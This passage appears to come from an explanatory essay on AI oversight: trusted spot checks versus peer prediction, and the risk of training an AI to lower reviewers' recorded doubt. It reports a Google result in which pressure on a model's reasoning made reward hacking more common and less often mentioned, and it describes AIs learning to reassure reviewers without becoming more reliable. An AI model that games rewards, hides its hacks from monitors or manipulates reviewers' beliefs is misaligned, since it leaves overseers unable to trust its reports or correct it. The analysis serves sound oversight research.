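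Only information from outside the group can expose a blind spot that all the reviewers share, and a company with access to trusted checks may not need peer comparisons. Gao and colleagues consider a simpler scheme that compares each person with a trusted evaluator on some randomly chosen items and pays a fixed amount for the rest. Honesty is then the best strategy whatever the others do. They prove that this scheme also needs fewer trusted checks than one that combines such checks with peer prediction, under a condition met by all the applicable peer methods they knew of. An earlier version worked well over three years in a large university class, where students graded each other's work and teaching assistants checked some of it. Peer methods remain an option when no trusted check is possible, but then nobody can find out whether all the reviewers share a blind spot.

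### Training an AI to lower recorded doubt

A company that collects reviewers' estimates of hidden faults may be tempted to train its AI to lower them. Suppose one method cuts the AI's fault rate from 25% to 20%, and the reviewers' average estimate falls from 25% to 22%. A second method leaves the fault rate at 25% but adds a longer, more confident summary, and the average estimate falls to 10%. Training to lower the estimates would favor the second method, so the AI would learn to reassure reviewers, much as the chatbots in *RLHS* learned to raise customers' expectations.

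Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a similar result in a different setting, a small training run outside the production models that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Words related to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which Google takes as evidence that the direct pressure caused the drop.

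This is only an analogy, because the model wrote its own reasoning and could stop mentioning the hacks, whereas lowering a reviewer's estimate means changing a person's mind. But in both cases, training reduces a sign of trouble without necessarily reducing the trouble.

How much the AI gains from reassuring reviewers depends on how the company uses their estimates:

| Use of the estimates | What the AI gains from a reassured reviewer |
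|---|---|
| Subtract them from the AI's reward | A higher reward every time |
| Choose what to check, then penalize confirmed faults | Fewer checks, so fewer penalties |
| The same, with extra weight on faults found by random checks | Nothing on average, if the checks find the faults |
| Keep them out of training | No direct gain |

In the second use, the AI loses points only for real faults, but its average penalty for a fault depends on how suspicious the change looks. Suppose the company checks every suspected change and one in 20 of the others, and the AI loses 10 points for each confirmed fault. It then loses 10 points for a fault in a suspicious-looking change, but an average of 0.5 for the same fault in a reassuring one. Multiplying the penalty by 20 when a random check finds the fault makes the two averages equal, but these rare, very large penalties make training less stable. The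 correction also does nothing about faults that the checker misses.

Belief-aware training doesn't fit neatly into the table. In theory, a low estimate by itself earns the AI no reward, provided the training system has access to what actually happened.

Keeping the estimates out of training seems the better default for now. The company would give up information that might have taught the AI which faults worry people most, but it could still train on the faults that checks confirm. It would also have a measure that the agent hadn't been directly trained to improve, which it could compare with random checks after each update. If reviewers' average estimate fell from 25% to 10% after an update, but 50 random checks still found 12 faulty changes, the new estimates would be too low. The 95% range for the true rate would be about 14% to 37%, and the company would have good reason to suspect that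 the agent had become more reassuring without becoming more reliable.
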